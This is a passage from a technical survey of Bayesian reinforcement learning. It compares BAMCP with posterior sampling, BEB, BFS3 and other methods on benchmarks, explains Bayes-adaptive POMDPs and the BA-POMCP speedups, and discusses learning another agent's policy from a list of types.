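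Like BAMCP, sparse-sampling methods search over future beliefs. In 2005 Wang and colleagues built a tree of hyperstates, each with its own posterior. At each node, their search samples a model from the posterior and examines the action that is best in that model. BFS3, by Asmuth and Littman (2011), instead keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node. It follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the next state whose value is most uncertain. Both methods update beliefs inside the tree, and they compute values with the Bellman equation, whereas BAMCP averages simulated returns. We can test whether planning for information is worthwhile by comparing BAMCP with posterior sampling or BEB, but comparing it with BFS3 only tests one way of doing such planning against another.

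### The case for the cheaper methods

For each action, posterior sampling draws one model and solves it as an ordinary MDP, whereas BAMCP draws a new model for every simulation. When the posterior is complicated and each sample takes a long Metropolis–Hastings run, this difference can determine which method is practical.

The simpler methods also have guarantees about how fast the agent learns. Researchers usually state these in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true model from the start. For a bandit with K arms and T pulls, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) bounds the expected regret of posterior sampling with Beta priors by a constant times √(KT ln T). With two arms and a constant of 1, the bound is 429 after 10,000 pulls and about 5,260 after a million, so the bound on the average loss per pull falls from 0.043 to 0.005. BEB's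 guarantee instead limits the number of steps on which the agent acts poorly to a polynomial in the size of the problem.

BAMCP has no comparable guarantee, because its convergence theorem does not bound the reward lost after a finite amount of planning. Even perfect planning would not guarantee a regret bound like the one above, since a Bayes-optimal agent with discounting can settle on the worse arm for good, as in the two-arm problem. Over a long run, that decision leads to high regret, even though it may be the best one for discounted return. In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) acknowledge that posterior sampling and BOSS have strong regret guarantees but consider discounted return the more demanding objective, because the agent must do well early.

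### The 2012 comparison

In their 2012 paper, Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with SBOSS, BEB and BFS3 on four standard problems. The Double-loop has nine states and two actions. Its two five-step loops meet at the starting state, and completing one gives a reward of 2, while completing the other gives 1. Grid5 and Grid10 are square grids, 5 and 10 cells wide, where moves occasionally fail and the only reward is opposite the start. The fourth problem is Dearden's maze, which has 264 states and three flags.

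Runs lasted 1,000 steps in the Double-loop and Grid5, 2,000 in Grid10 and 20,000 in the maze. Algorithms could plan for up to 0.25 seconds per step in the Double-loop, 1 second in the grids and 1.5 seconds in the maze. Guez and colleagues tried many parameter settings for each competing algorithm in every domain, including ten bonus sizes for BEB and fifteen combinations for SBOSS, and reported the best setting within the time limit. BAMCP used the same exploration constant throughout and ran as many simulations as the time allowed.

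The table shows the average total reward. The last two rows are older results that Guez and colleagues took from Strens (2000), which gave no planning times. Bayesian Q-learning, by Dearden and colleagues, keeps a distribution over action values instead of over models.

| Method | Double-loop | Grid5 | Grid10 | Dearden's maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 ± 1.5 | 72.9 ± 3 | 32.7 ± 3 | 965.2 ± 73 |
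| BFS3 | 382.2 ± 1.5 | 66 ± 5 | 10.4 ± 2 | 240.9 ± 46 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 ± 3 | 59.3 ± 4 | 21.8 ± 2 | 671.3 ± 126 |
| BEB | 386 ± 0 | 67.5 ± 3 | 10 ± 1 | 184.6 ± 35 |
| Posterior sampling | 377 ± 1 | – | – | – |
| Bayesian Q-learning | 326 ± 31 | – | – | 817.6 ± 29 |

BAMCP had the highest average in every domain, but its lead varied widely. In the Double-loop, an agent that already knew the environment could collect 400 in 1,000 steps. BAMCP collected 387.6 and BEB 386, so looking ahead over beliefs gained almost nothing there. In Grid10, BAMCP collected one and a half times as much as SBOSS and three times as much as BEB. In the maze, it collected 44% more than SBOSS and four times as much as BFS3, but only 18% more than the old result for Bayesian Q-learning.

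BFS3 does badly in the maze because its upper bounds stay too high. Every reward is many steps away, so the bounds don't come down until the search has expanded the whole tree to that depth, even if one simulation happens to reach the goal. BAMCP averages returns, so a single successful simulation immediately steers the search toward the path it took. Extra computation improved BAMCP, but SBOSS got worse with more samples because a larger merged model is more optimistic, which makes the agent explore too much. BEB could not use extra time, and its best bonus differed between domains.

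The maze result does not isolate the benefit of planning for information. BAMCP also had help from its learned rollout policy. Posterior sampling, the most widely used of the methods that need little computation, has a score only in the Double-loop. Strens had run it in the maze too, but in a version where the agent knew the layout. The scores are undiscounted totals, although BAMCP plans for discounted reward, and Guez and colleagues expected this mismatch to put their method at a disadvantage.

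### An infinite grid and a wrong prior

Guez and colleagues then tested their planner on the infinite grid, where the chance of a reward in a cell is pᵢqⱼ, the product of its column and row parameters. The agent can collect each reward once. Posterior sampling, BOSS and BEB cannot be applied directly, because they have to solve a complete model and the grid has infinitely many states. BFS3 would have to approximate a new posterior at every node of its search tree. The experiment therefore compares the planner only with a weak baseline, an agent that moves at random.

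In the main version, the column parameters pᵢ follow Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3, and the row parameters qⱼ follow Beta(2,1), with a mean of 2/3. Following column i yields 2pᵢ/3 rewards per cell on average, and following row j yields qⱼ/3. A very good column can therefore yield nearly 2/3 per cell, while a row yields at most 1/3, so an agent that knows this should look for a good column.

To test the effect of a wrong prior, Guez and colleagues swapped the two distributions in BAMCP's prior. The swap leaves the expected density of rewards at 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the agent is right about how common rewards are but wrongly believes that the rows are worth searching for. Over 200 steps in 50 sampled grids, with a discount factor of 0.97, BAMCP collected more reward with the correct prior than with the swapped one, and more planning time improved its results.

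So BAMCP can benefit from detailed knowledge of an environment's structure, but it performs worse when that knowledge is wrong. The experiment cannot show how close BAMCP came to the best possible behavior, because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal policy for this grid.

### Changing direction along a chain

Guez and colleagues published a more direct argument against posterior sampling in 2014. Their first example is a row of 2x + 1 states with the agent in the middle. The agent can step left or right, and there is a reward of 1 at one end. It knows everything except which end has the reward, and it considers both equally likely. It can find out only by reaching an end.

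A Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and keeps going. It reaches an end in x steps, and if the reward isn't there, it walks 2x steps to the other end. An agent that draws a new posterior sample at every step moves left or right with equal probability each time. This random walk takes x² steps on average to reach an end, which for x = 10 is 100 steps instead of 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted reward is about 0.41 for the Bayes-optimal agent and 0.05 for posterior sampling.

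The usual fix is to keep each sampled model for longer. PSRL, which Osband and colleagues proposed in 2013, draws a model, follows that model's best policy for several steps or an entire episode, and then draws again. In the chain, an agent that keeps its sample until it reaches an end does exactly as well as the Bayes-optimal agent.

Guez and colleagues answer by changing the example slightly, so that the agent starts one step from the left end. It makes sense to check that end first, since doing so takes one step and little is lost if the reward isn't there. But the two models are still equally probable, so an agent that commits to a sampled model sets out for the far end half the time. With x = 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, the Bayes-optimal agent has an expected value of about 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the committed agent. As the chain grows, the committed agent's value falls to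 half the optimum, because it chooses which possibility to test by probability alone and ignores how long the test takes. This loss comes from discounting, since both agents would eventually find the reward.

BOSS has a different weakness. Its optimism leads to poor choices when a bad outcome is severe. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or −10 with equal probability, and the other gives 0. The first action has an expected reward of −4.5, so the agent should take the second. Posterior sampling takes the first half the time, for an expected reward of −2.25. BOSS takes it if even one of its sampled models gives it a reward of 1. With five samples this happens 31 times in 32, and the expected reward is −4.36. Averaging over the posterior is enough to find the right action here, without planning for information.

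### Eating unknown mushrooms

These examples are artificial, and the agent's prior in them is exactly right. Guez and colleagues therefore built a task from a public collection of 8,124 mushroom records. Each record lists 22 attributes, such as odor and color, and whether the mushroom is poisonous. The agent sees the attributes of a random mushroom and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and ignoring a mushroom gives 0. About 52% are edible, so eating at random loses 4.6 per mushroom on average. If the agent has no later use for what it learns, eating makes sense only when the mushroom is at least 75% likely to be edible.

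The agent's model assumed that mushrooms fall into an unknown number of clusters, each with its own typical attributes and chance of being poisonous. Real mushrooms may not fit this description. BAMCP and posterior sampling used the same model, and runs lasted 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.97.

Starting with no labeled examples, BAMCP earned a positive average return over 50 runs, so it did better than an agent that never eats. Posterior sampling did worse. Its return rose considerably when it was given 5 or 15 labeled examples, but stayed below BAMCP's. Posterior sampling did even worse when it committed to each sample for 1/(1 − γ) steps, about 33 here, because it reacted more slowly to what it had just eaten.

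Guez and colleagues attribute the gap to excessive optimism, which they examined in a synthetic version. Each subtask offers three arms whose payoffs can be 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, all equally likely at first, for an average of −0.8. The agent can pull arms or move on to the next subtask. If every subtask is of a new type, nothing the agent learns will be useful again, and it should skip them all. Posterior sampling draws a possible payoff for each arm and pulls an arm if any of the draws is positive, which happens with probability 1 − (3/5)³ = 0.784. If the same few types keep returning, what the agent learns from an early loss can lead to much larger gains later, which an agent that always skips would miss. No fixed amount of optimism therefore suits both situations. BAMCP explored when types recurred and earned a positive return, and it skipped more subtasks as they became more varied, which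 kept its return near zero.

This supports planning for information where mistakes lose a lot of reward and early rewards matter most. Guez and colleagues left open which other problems justify the computation. They note that in bandits with a discount factor close to 1, simple rules often come so close to the optimum that the extra computation hardly improves results.

### An independent benchmark

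The inventors of BAMCP ran all of these experiments. Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015) ran an independent comparison in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* and criticized the usual way of testing. Researchers had tested on a few fixed environments whose details they knew, so they could easily fit a method to them by accident. Castronovo and colleagues instead drew many environments at random from a distribution and averaged the discounted returns.

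The experiments covered three families of environments: a five-state chain, a random version of the Double-loop, and a 5 × 5 grid. In one set of runs, the agent's prior was the distribution that had produced the environments. In the other, the agent had an inaccurate prior under which every action was equally likely to lead to any state. Each method ran with a wide range of parameter settings, and its computing time was recorded.

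Besides BAMCP, BFS3, SBOSS and BEB, the benchmark included ε-greedy, which plans with a single estimated model and sometimes acts at random. It also included the group's own OPPS-DS, which takes thousands of simple formulas for choosing actions, tests them on environments drawn from the prior, and uses the best one in the real environment. The benchmark did not include posterior sampling. The table shows each method's best score across all computing times.

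| Method | Chain, accurate prior | Chain, inaccurate | Double-loop, accurate | Grid, accurate | Grid, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPS-DS | 42.47 | 39.29 | 3.10 | 7.03 | 1.09 |
| BEB | 41.72 | 38.34 | 3.09 | 6.76 | 0.29 |
| ε-greedy | 40.62 | 37.69 | 3.05 | 6.90 | 0.63 |
| BFS3 | 39.84 | 36.87 | 2.90 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| SBOSS | 35.90 | 38.77 | 2.81 | 4.50 | 0.29 |
| BAMCP | 35.56 | 33.87 | 3.11 | 6.43 | 0.51 |
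| Random | 31.12 | 31.67 | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

BAMCP came first in every test in 2012, but not in this later comparison. With an accurate prior, it matched the leaders in the Double-loop, was slightly behind in the grid and did poorly in the chain. In the chain and the grid, the best setting for ε-greedy was ε = 0, so an agent that never explored on purpose outscored BAMCP, which plans for information.

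With an accurate prior, the benchmark measures exactly what the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes, so that policy's true average must be at least as high as that of any method in the table. BAMCP's low score in the chain therefore means that its search was far from Bayes-optimal. More computation did not close the gap. The tests went up to 25,000 nodes per step, but the best setting created 2,500. Castronovo and colleagues caution that their benchmark compares implementations, and their version of BAMCP may have differed from the original in ways that matter, such as the rollout policy.

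The ranking depended on computing time. With very little time per step, SBOSS was the first method to beat random play. With about 100 times more time, BEB reached the level of OPPS-DS in every family when the prior was accurate. With another hundredfold increase, BFS3 caught up in the chain and BAMCP in the Double-loop, but neither caught up in the grid. OPPS-DS is fast once the agent starts acting but needs at least a minute of preparation.

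In the grid, the inaccurate prior lowered scores more than any choice of method did, with the best score falling from 7.03 to 1.09. The accurate prior allows only two outcomes for a move, success or staying put, so one successful move raises the predicted chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3. The inaccurate prior gives a count of 1 to each of 25 cells, so one success raises the prediction from 1/25 to only 2/26, and it takes 24 successes in a row to reach 51%. The agent has to learn this separately for every cell and direction. BEB fell from near the top to the level of random play, while BAMCP stayed somewhat above that level. OPPS-DS performed best overall with the inaccurate prior.

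A prior that is both wrong and confident can permanently prevent an agent from finding the best action. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove this for their own exploration method with a two-armed bandit. If the prior favors the worse arm and expresses little uncertainty, then with high probability the agent keeps choosing that arm indefinitely.

### Comparisons since 2025

EUBRL descends from the bonus methods. It estimates how much the plausible models disagree about an action and converts this into a weight between 0 and 1. The agent plans with a mixture of the estimated reward and the uncertainty, so when the uncertainty has a weight of 0.9, the reward estimate has a weight of only 0.1. An ordinary bonus method adds its bonus to the full estimate, even when that estimate is unreliable. EUBRL then solves the average model with beliefs held fixed, so it does not look ahead to what the agent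 will learn. Ma and Lee prove regret bounds for it that are close to the best possible.

Ma and Lee tested EUBRL on a task with the same nine states, two actions and 1,000 steps as the 2012 Double-loop, and it scored 395 out of a possible 400. RMAX, a 2002 method that assumes the highest possible reward for anything unfamiliar, scored 394. Both scores are above BAMCP's 387.6, though Ma and Lee did not run BAMCP. Planning with the average model and no bonus scored only 233, so the task does require exploration, but a simple rule is enough. BAMCP's narrow win in the Double-loop is therefore no longer evidence in its favor. Posterior sampling did poorly as Ma and Lee enlarged DeepSea, a harder grid task with a single distant reward. They suspect that it draws new samples too often, which would be the same fault it had in the chain.

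In August 2026, a simple method called D* beat BAMCP. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) compared the two in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, using 10 × 10 grids that a wall divides in two, with one opening at an unknown place. D*, a standard method in robotics, treats every unseen cell as free, follows the shortest path and plans again whenever it hits a wall. With 80 possible horizontal walls, D* reached the goal in 24.6 steps on average and BAMCP in 28.4. D* took about 0.01 seconds per grid and BAMCP about 31 seconds.

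However, Panda and colleagues gave BAMCP a poor prior, in which each cell was a wall or not independently of the others. BAMCP does not require this independence, as the infinite grid experiment of 2012 shows, although Panda and colleagues argue that it does. It could instead have drawn one of the 80 possible worlds at the start of each simulation. BAMCP also used random rollouts, which often went more than 100 steps without finding the goal. It did best when the prior gave each cell a 40% chance of being a wall, although only about 10% of cells were walls, because more walls left the rollouts less room to wander.

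The same paper contains evidence in favor of planning for information. Panda and colleagues' own tree search keeps a list of the worlds that are still possible and replaces random rollouts with ten sensible strategies. It reached the goal in 21.2 steps, 14% fewer than D*, because it approached the wall in a way that avoided doubling back. When the wall could be horizontal or vertical, the advantage shrank to 2%, and planning for all 160 worlds took 834 seconds, compared with 0.06 for D*. Looking ahead was worthwhile when the prior narrowed the possibilities enough for a clever route to exist.

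*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adapted BAMCP to tasks such as visiting several places in order while avoiding others. On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the adapted method learned two of four tasks in 75 episodes, compared with 125 for a learner that builds no model. The paper did not test posterior sampling or a bonus method, so the faster learning may come from having a model at all. None of these three papers repeats the maze, the infinite grid, the mushroom task or the 2015 benchmark.

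## What changes when the agent cannot see the state it is in?

With a Dirichlet prior, an agent that sees its state learns transition probabilities by counting transitions. In a POMDP it sees only observations, so it doesn't know which transition occurred. Suppose some of the shop's customers want to buy and others are only browsing, and the shop can't tell them apart. If a customer sees the advertisement and keeps browsing, either the advertisement has put off a buyer or a visitor who never meant to buy has ignored it, so the shop doesn't know which count to increase.

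Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007) solved this problem in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* by making the counts part of the hidden state. Their model is called the Bayes-adaptive POMDP (BA-POMDP). Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) worked out the theory in full in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*.

### Hidden counts

In the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP, a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent should open the other. The agent can listen first, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door ends the episode, and the next episode starts with the tiger behind a random door.

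In the version that Ross and colleagues studied, the agent doesn't know how reliable its hearing is. For each position of the tiger, it starts with a count of 5 for the correct sound and 3 for the wrong one, so it expects to hear correctly 5/8 of the time. Suppose it listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times. If the tiger is on the left, the agent heard correctly twice, so the counts for that position become 7 and 3, and the probability of hearing these two sounds was 5/8 × 6/9 = 5/12. If the tiger is on the right, the agent heard wrongly twice, so the counts for that position become 5 and 5, and the probability was 3/8 × 4/9 = 1/6. The agent therefore believes that the tiger is on the left with probability 5/7, or about 71%.

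An agent certain of its 62.5% accuracy would put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 74%. The learning agent is less sure because the repeated sound may mean that its hearing is poor when the tiger is on the right. Its beliefs about its hearing now depend on where it thinks the tiger is, so it needs a joint distribution over its hearing accuracy and the tiger's location.

In general, the agent may be unsure of two sets of probabilities. The transition probabilities determine the next state, and the observation probabilities determine what the agent perceives there. Let φ(s, a, s′) count transitions from s to s′ under action a, and let ψ(s′, a, z) count how often observation z followed when a led to s′. The triple ⟨s, φ, ψ⟩ is an augmented state. It corresponds to the hyperstate of a BAMDP, except that the agent can't see any part of it. The transition equation is

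P(s′, φ′, ψ′, z | s, φ, ψ, a) = [φ(s, a, s′) / Σₛ″ φ(s, a, s″)] × [ψ(s′, a, z) / Σ_z′ ψ(s′, a, z′)]

if φ′ and ψ′ are the old tables with 1 added to the two counts in the numerators. For any other φ′ or ψ′, the probability is zero. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, still defines the BA-POMDP by this factorization.

Everything on the right-hand side is known once the augmented state is given, so the BA-POMDP is an ordinary POMDP with a known model. An optimal policy for it accounts for the reward an action would bring and for what the action would reveal about both the current state and the model.

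At the start, every augmented state in the agent's belief has the same prior counts, and only s is uncertain. Each possible sequence of past states then leads to its own pair of count tables, so the posterior is a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions. Ross and colleagues prove that the belief after t steps contains at most |S|ᵗ⁺¹ augmented states, where |S| is the number of environment states. With 64 states, the bound is about 17 million after three steps.

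### When the belief settles on the wrong model

If an observer who could see the states kept the two tables, their proportions would approach the true probabilities for every state and action that occurred often enough. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017) warn in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the agent's belief need not approach the true probabilities. The agent never sees these tables, and different tables may explain its observations equally well.

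The Tiger problem shows how this can happen. Let all four observation counts start at 1, and suppose the agent doesn't see its rewards. By listening several times per episode, it can learn that the sounds within an episode tend to agree. But a model in which it usually hears the tiger on the correct side predicts the same sounds as a mirror-image model in which it usually hears it on the wrong side. The two models have equal prior probability, so their posterior probabilities stay equal. However long the agent listens, it still believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door.

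Starting counts of 5 and 3 break the tie because they favor correct hearing. The prior density at the true accuracy of 85% is (0.85/0.15)⁴, or about 1,000, times the density at its mirror image of 15%. With enough data, the agent's odds in favor of the true model approach that ratio, and more listening can't raise them further. The agent learns from experience how consistent the sounds are, but it relies on the prior to know which door they indicate.

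Ross and colleagues warn that when an agent has to learn both transition and observation probabilities from an uninformative prior, its belief may converge to an incorrect model. The agent may then predict its observations correctly but misjudge the rewards and act badly. This doesn't happen if the agent sees its rewards and includes them in the belief update. In the Tiger problem, the reward for opening a door would reveal where the tiger had been, which would rule out the mirror-image model.

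Experiments by Ross and colleagues show that learning can succeed when the prior supplies enough structure. In RockSample, a robot on a small grid has to collect samples from good rocks and avoid bad ones. It can check a rock from a distance, but it doesn't know how reliable its sensor is. They had it assume that reliability depends only on distance, so every check also provides evidence about other rocks. With two rocks on a 3 × 3 grid, the robot performed as well after 50 episodes as one that knew the true model. When it started with an overconfident prior, equivalent to 16 correct readings and one wrong one, it needed about 80 episodes to come close.

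### Planning before tree search

The counts can grow without limit, so a BA-POMDP has infinitely many augmented states. Ross and colleagues observed that adding 1 to a large count hardly changes a probability. They proved that a planner can make the state space finite by capping the counts, and lose only a bounded amount of value. But the cap has to be very high. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 1 in total return, their formula caps the total count for each state-action pair at about 3.5 million.

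The planner therefore uses exhaustive look-ahead from the current belief, considering every action and every possible observation to a fixed depth and computing a new belief at each node. With 13 actions and three observations, this requires up to 39 belief updates at the first level and 1,521 at the second. To keep the updates manageable, the planner stores only a limited number of augmented states in each belief. In the Tiger problem, it performed well when it kept only the two most probable states.

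### Tree search with particles

Katt and colleagues introduced BA-POMCP in 2017, applying POMCP's tree search to the BA-POMDP. BA-POMCP represents the belief as a set of particles, 1,000 by default, each holding a guess at the current state and a pair of count tables.

After every real action and observation, BA-POMCP updates the particles by rejection sampling. As in POMCP, it simulates the real action from randomly chosen particles and keeps only the results whose simulated observation matches the real one. It also adds 1 to the corresponding counts in each particle it keeps, and continues until the new belief has 1,000 particles.

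In the Tiger problem, about half of the simulated sounds match the real one at first, so refilling the belief takes about 2,000 attempts. For an observation with a probability of 1% under the current particles, refilling takes about 100,000. Rejection sampling can also leave many near-copies of a few particles, which limits how far the method scales. When an episode ends, BA-POMCP draws new starting states but keeps the counts, so the agent retains what it has learned about the model.

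The method depends on changing the models inside the particles. Reweighting a fixed set of models is also valid under Bayes' rule, but it works only if one of those models is already nearly right. *BADDr* (Katt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on the Tiger problem, using neural networks instead of count tables. Reweighting needed 128 models to perform about as well as updating 8.

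BA-POMCP chooses an action by searching a tree of histories, as POMCP does, but its simulations also track the counts. At each step, a simulation draws transition and observation probabilities from the Dirichlet distributions that the counts define, uses them to draw a next state and an observation, and adds 1 to the corresponding counts.

Because these updates would otherwise change the agent's real belief, every simulation has to begin by copying the particle. The number of counts in a particle is

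|S|² × |A| + |S| × |A| × |Ω|

where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. The Tiger problem has two states, three actions and two observations, so a particle has 24 counts. In larger problems copying takes up much of the planning time, even though a 20-step simulation changes at most 20 transition counts and 20 observation counts.

### Three ways to save time

Katt and colleagues reduced this work by root sampling of the model, expected models and linked states.

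With root sampling of the model, each simulation starts by drawing one complete set of transition and observation probabilities from the particle's counts, and uses that set until the simulation ends. The counts don't change during the simulation, so the search doesn't have to copy them. The search can also use lazy sampling, as BAMCP does.

In BAMCP, Guez and colleagues' method for visible states, root sampling takes a single draw because the model is the hidden part of the state. A BA-POMCP particle instead contains counts, which describe a distribution over models and would normally change during the simulation. BA-POMCP therefore has to sample a particle and then sample a model from that particle's counts.

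Root sampling, which draws one model at the start of a simulation and keeps it fixed, gives every simulated history the same probability as updating the counts at each step. For example, a particle might have the tiger on the left and counts of 5 for the correct sound and 3 for the wrong one. If the simulation updates the counts after each sound, the probability of two correct sounds in a row is 5/8 × 6/9 = 5/12. If it draws an accuracy p once and keeps it, the probability is the average of p² over a Beta(5,3) distribution, which is also 5/12. In an extended version of the paper, Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) prove the general case by showing that each transition added to a history multiplies its probability under root sampling by the relevant count divided by the total, as in the BA-POMDP. The search therefore converges to the same near-optimal values as POMCP would on the BA-POMDP. The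 proof relies on Silver and Veness's analysis of POMCP, so the doubts about the convergence rate apply here too.

Expected models save time when a simulation does update its counts. The simulation draws the next state directly, in proportion to the counts, instead of first drawing a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution. Each next state has the same chance either way, because the counts divided by their total equal the mean of that distribution. With 64 possible next states, this avoids generating 64 random probabilities for a single draw.

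Linked states make particles faster to copy. Each particle stores its current state, a link to a shared, fixed table of counts, and a short list of later additions. To copy a particle, the search copies the link and the list. When the list exceeds a set length (30 in the experiments), the program merges it with the old table into a new one. Particles must keep their updated counts after each real step, so linked states remain useful in the belief update even when the search uses root sampling.

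### What the experiments tested

In the Tiger problem, Katt and colleagues gave the agent accurate knowledge of the transitions and the same 5-to-3 prior on the accuracy of its hearing. They tested every combination of the three techniques, averaging each one's results over 10,000 runs of 100 episodes. The agents improved with experience, and all variants did equally well when they ran the same number of simulations (100, 1,000 or 10,000). Root sampling slightly slowed the search, because copying 24 counts takes so little time that avoiding it gains nothing.

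The larger test was a computer network. Each computer is either working or failing, and the agent can't see which. At each step, it can ping a computer to check it, reboot one or do nothing. A ping costs 1, a reboot costs 20 and repairs the computer, and every failing computer costs 10 per step. With n computers, there are 2ⁿ states, 2n + 1 actions and three observations: working, failing or nothing. The formula gives the number of counts per particle:

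| Computers | States | Actions | Counts per particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 616 |
| 6 | 64 | 13 | 55,744 |
| 7 | 128 | 15 | 251,520 |
| 9 | 512 | 19 | 5,009,920 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 | 22,084,608 |

Katt and colleagues tested learning from an inaccurate prior on a problem with three computers. To build the prior, they randomly raised or lowered each true transition probability by 0.15 and gave each resulting distribution the weight of 20 observations. The agent knew how pings worked but had to learn the transitions. Its performance improved over 100 episodes with only 100 simulations per action. The three techniques again did not noticeably change the quality of its decisions.

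They then measured how large a network each variant could handle if it had to complete 1,000 simulations within five seconds. Plain BA-POMCP took more than four seconds with about 200,000 counts. Adding any one technique roughly halved the time, and the paper reports that combinations could handle up to "5 million parameters (10 computers)". By the paper's own formula, nine computers have 5 million counts and ten have 22 million, so the largest problem had either fewer computers or more counts than stated. The paper also gives about 150 counts for three computers, although the formula gives 140 for two and 616 for three.

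The final comparison used six computers and 55,744 counts. Plain BA-POMCP reached an average return of about −198 with up to five seconds per action. The variant with all three techniques matched that in under two seconds and reached about −190 in under three. Expected models seemed to contribute most of the improvement. Exhaustive look-ahead finished in a reasonable time in only one setting, with 50 particles and a depth of one step, which is too shallow for this problem.

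The gain in return is small. One computer that stays broken for a whole 20-step episode lowers the return by about 128 after discounting, and the gap of 8 is less than the loss from one computer failing for a single step at the start. Katt and colleagues do not report the best possible return for this network, so it is unknown how far the agent was from optimal behavior. They also gave the agent an accurate prior. With an inaccurate one, better planning would have brought each method closer to the best policy for the wrong model, and the scores would have been hard to interpret. The six-computer result is therefore evidence of faster planning, while the evidence for learning comes from the Tiger problem and the three-computer network, where the agent already knew part of the model.

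The tables grow roughly fourfold with each added computer, and the three techniques don't change that. Later versions replaced the single large table by describing the state as separate features, as in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018), or by using neural networks, as in BADDr.

Nguyen, Katt and colleagues tried a neural version on real robots in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023). In one task, a wheeled robot delivered three tools to a person who needed them in an order the robot didn't know. It could see the person's progress, but not which tool came next. The search ran 1,024 simulations per action, which took about 2.5 seconds. After three episodes, the robot performed almost as well as a planner that knew the order. In another task, it learned within ten episodes which of two people worked faster. The robot already had a reliable simulator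 of its own movements, and in the first task it only had to learn which of six possible orders was right, starting from a prior that weighted them equally.

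## How does learning another agent's policy differ from learning transition parameters?

The delivery robot had to learn about the person it served. Many other environments also contain people, robots or programs whose choices affect what happens next. A planner can treat their behavior as another unknown property of the environment or model each of them as an agent that follows a policy.

### Folding a policy into the environment

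Suppose the agent drives a car and keeps meeting the same other driver at junctions around a town. The state s gives the positions of both cars. The agent chooses an action a, such as going or waiting, and at the same moment the other driver chooses an action x, such as yielding or pushing ahead. The next state depends on both choices through T(s′ | s, a, x). If the other driver follows a fixed policy π(x | s) that depends only on the visible state, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities

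P(s′ | s, a) = Σₓ π(x | s) T(s′ | s, a, x)

*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses this sum and averages the rewards over the other agent's actions in the same way. Suppose the agent gets through a junction with probability 0.95 if the other driver yields and 0.15 if not. If the driver yields 90% of the time, the agent's overall probability of getting through is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87.

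An agent that doesn't know π can put a Dirichlet prior on P and count which states follow each state and action. If it knows the rewards, it can then use BAMCP unchanged, without knowing that another driver exists.

But folding discards what the agent knows about physics. The 0.87 combines the driver's habits with the condition of the road. If ice lowers the two chances of getting through to 0.7 and 0.1, an agent that has kept the policy separate can calculate the new probability, 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. An agent that has learned only the 0.87 has to relearn the probability on the icy road. With folding, the agent also keeps separate counts for going and waiting, although seeing the other driver yield is equally informative in both cases.

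The agent also keeps separate counts for each junction, even though a single policy produces the driver's behavior at all of them. With 50 junctions, two actions for the agent and five possible outcomes per action, the folded model has 50 × 2 × 4 = 400 free probabilities. If the agent knows the physics and learns only how often the driver yields at each junction, it has 50 probabilities to learn. If it knows that the driver follows one of two complete policies, it needs to track only the probability of the first policy.

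A type is a complete candidate policy, which gives the other agent's action probabilities after any history. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that an agent with a list of types can plan for situations it has never encountered, because each type specifies what the other agent would do there.

### Two types of driver

Suppose there are two types of driver. A considerate driver yields with probability 0.9 at every junction, and a pushy driver yields with probability 0.1. The agent initially considers them equally likely. If the other driver yields at the first three meetings, the probability that the driver is considerate becomes

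0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 729/730 ≈ 99.9%

The agent now expects the driver to yield about 90% of the time at every junction in town, including those where it has never met the driver.

An agent that counts yields at each junction separately learns more slowly. If it starts with a Beta(1,1) prior for each junction and all three meetings took place at the same one, it predicts a yield with probability 4/5 = 0.8 at that junction and still 0.5 at every other.

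These predictions lead to different actions. If going is worth 1 when the other driver yields and −4 when they don't, and waiting is worth 0, then going is better than waiting when the probability of a yield is above 0.8. The agent with the two types goes at every junction. The agent with counts is indifferent at the familiar junction. It waits at the others unless it expects to gain useful information by going.

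Suppose the driver yields 60% of the time. If the agent keeps counts, its estimate converges to 0.6 wherever the two keep meeting, and it learns to wait there. If it uses the list of types instead, each yield multiplies the odds in favor of the considerate type by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. After 60 yields and 40 refusals, the odds are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. The agent is then practically certain that the driver yields 90% of the time, so it goes at every junction, expecting to gain 0.5 each time but losing 1 on average.

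More planning does not correct this mistake, because an agent that is certain of a type expects to learn nothing more. Under Bayes' rule, a type's weight depends on how well it fits relative to the other types, so a type that fits badly can still gain all the weight if the others fit worse. If the driver yields exactly half the time, the difference between yields and refusals follows a random walk, so the agent's belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one type and near-certainty in the other.

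### What kind of unknown it is

The table compares the two approaches in their usual forms.

| | Transition parameters, learned by counting | Another agent's policy, learned from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the unknown | Continuous probabilities for each state and action | One of a finite number of complete policies |
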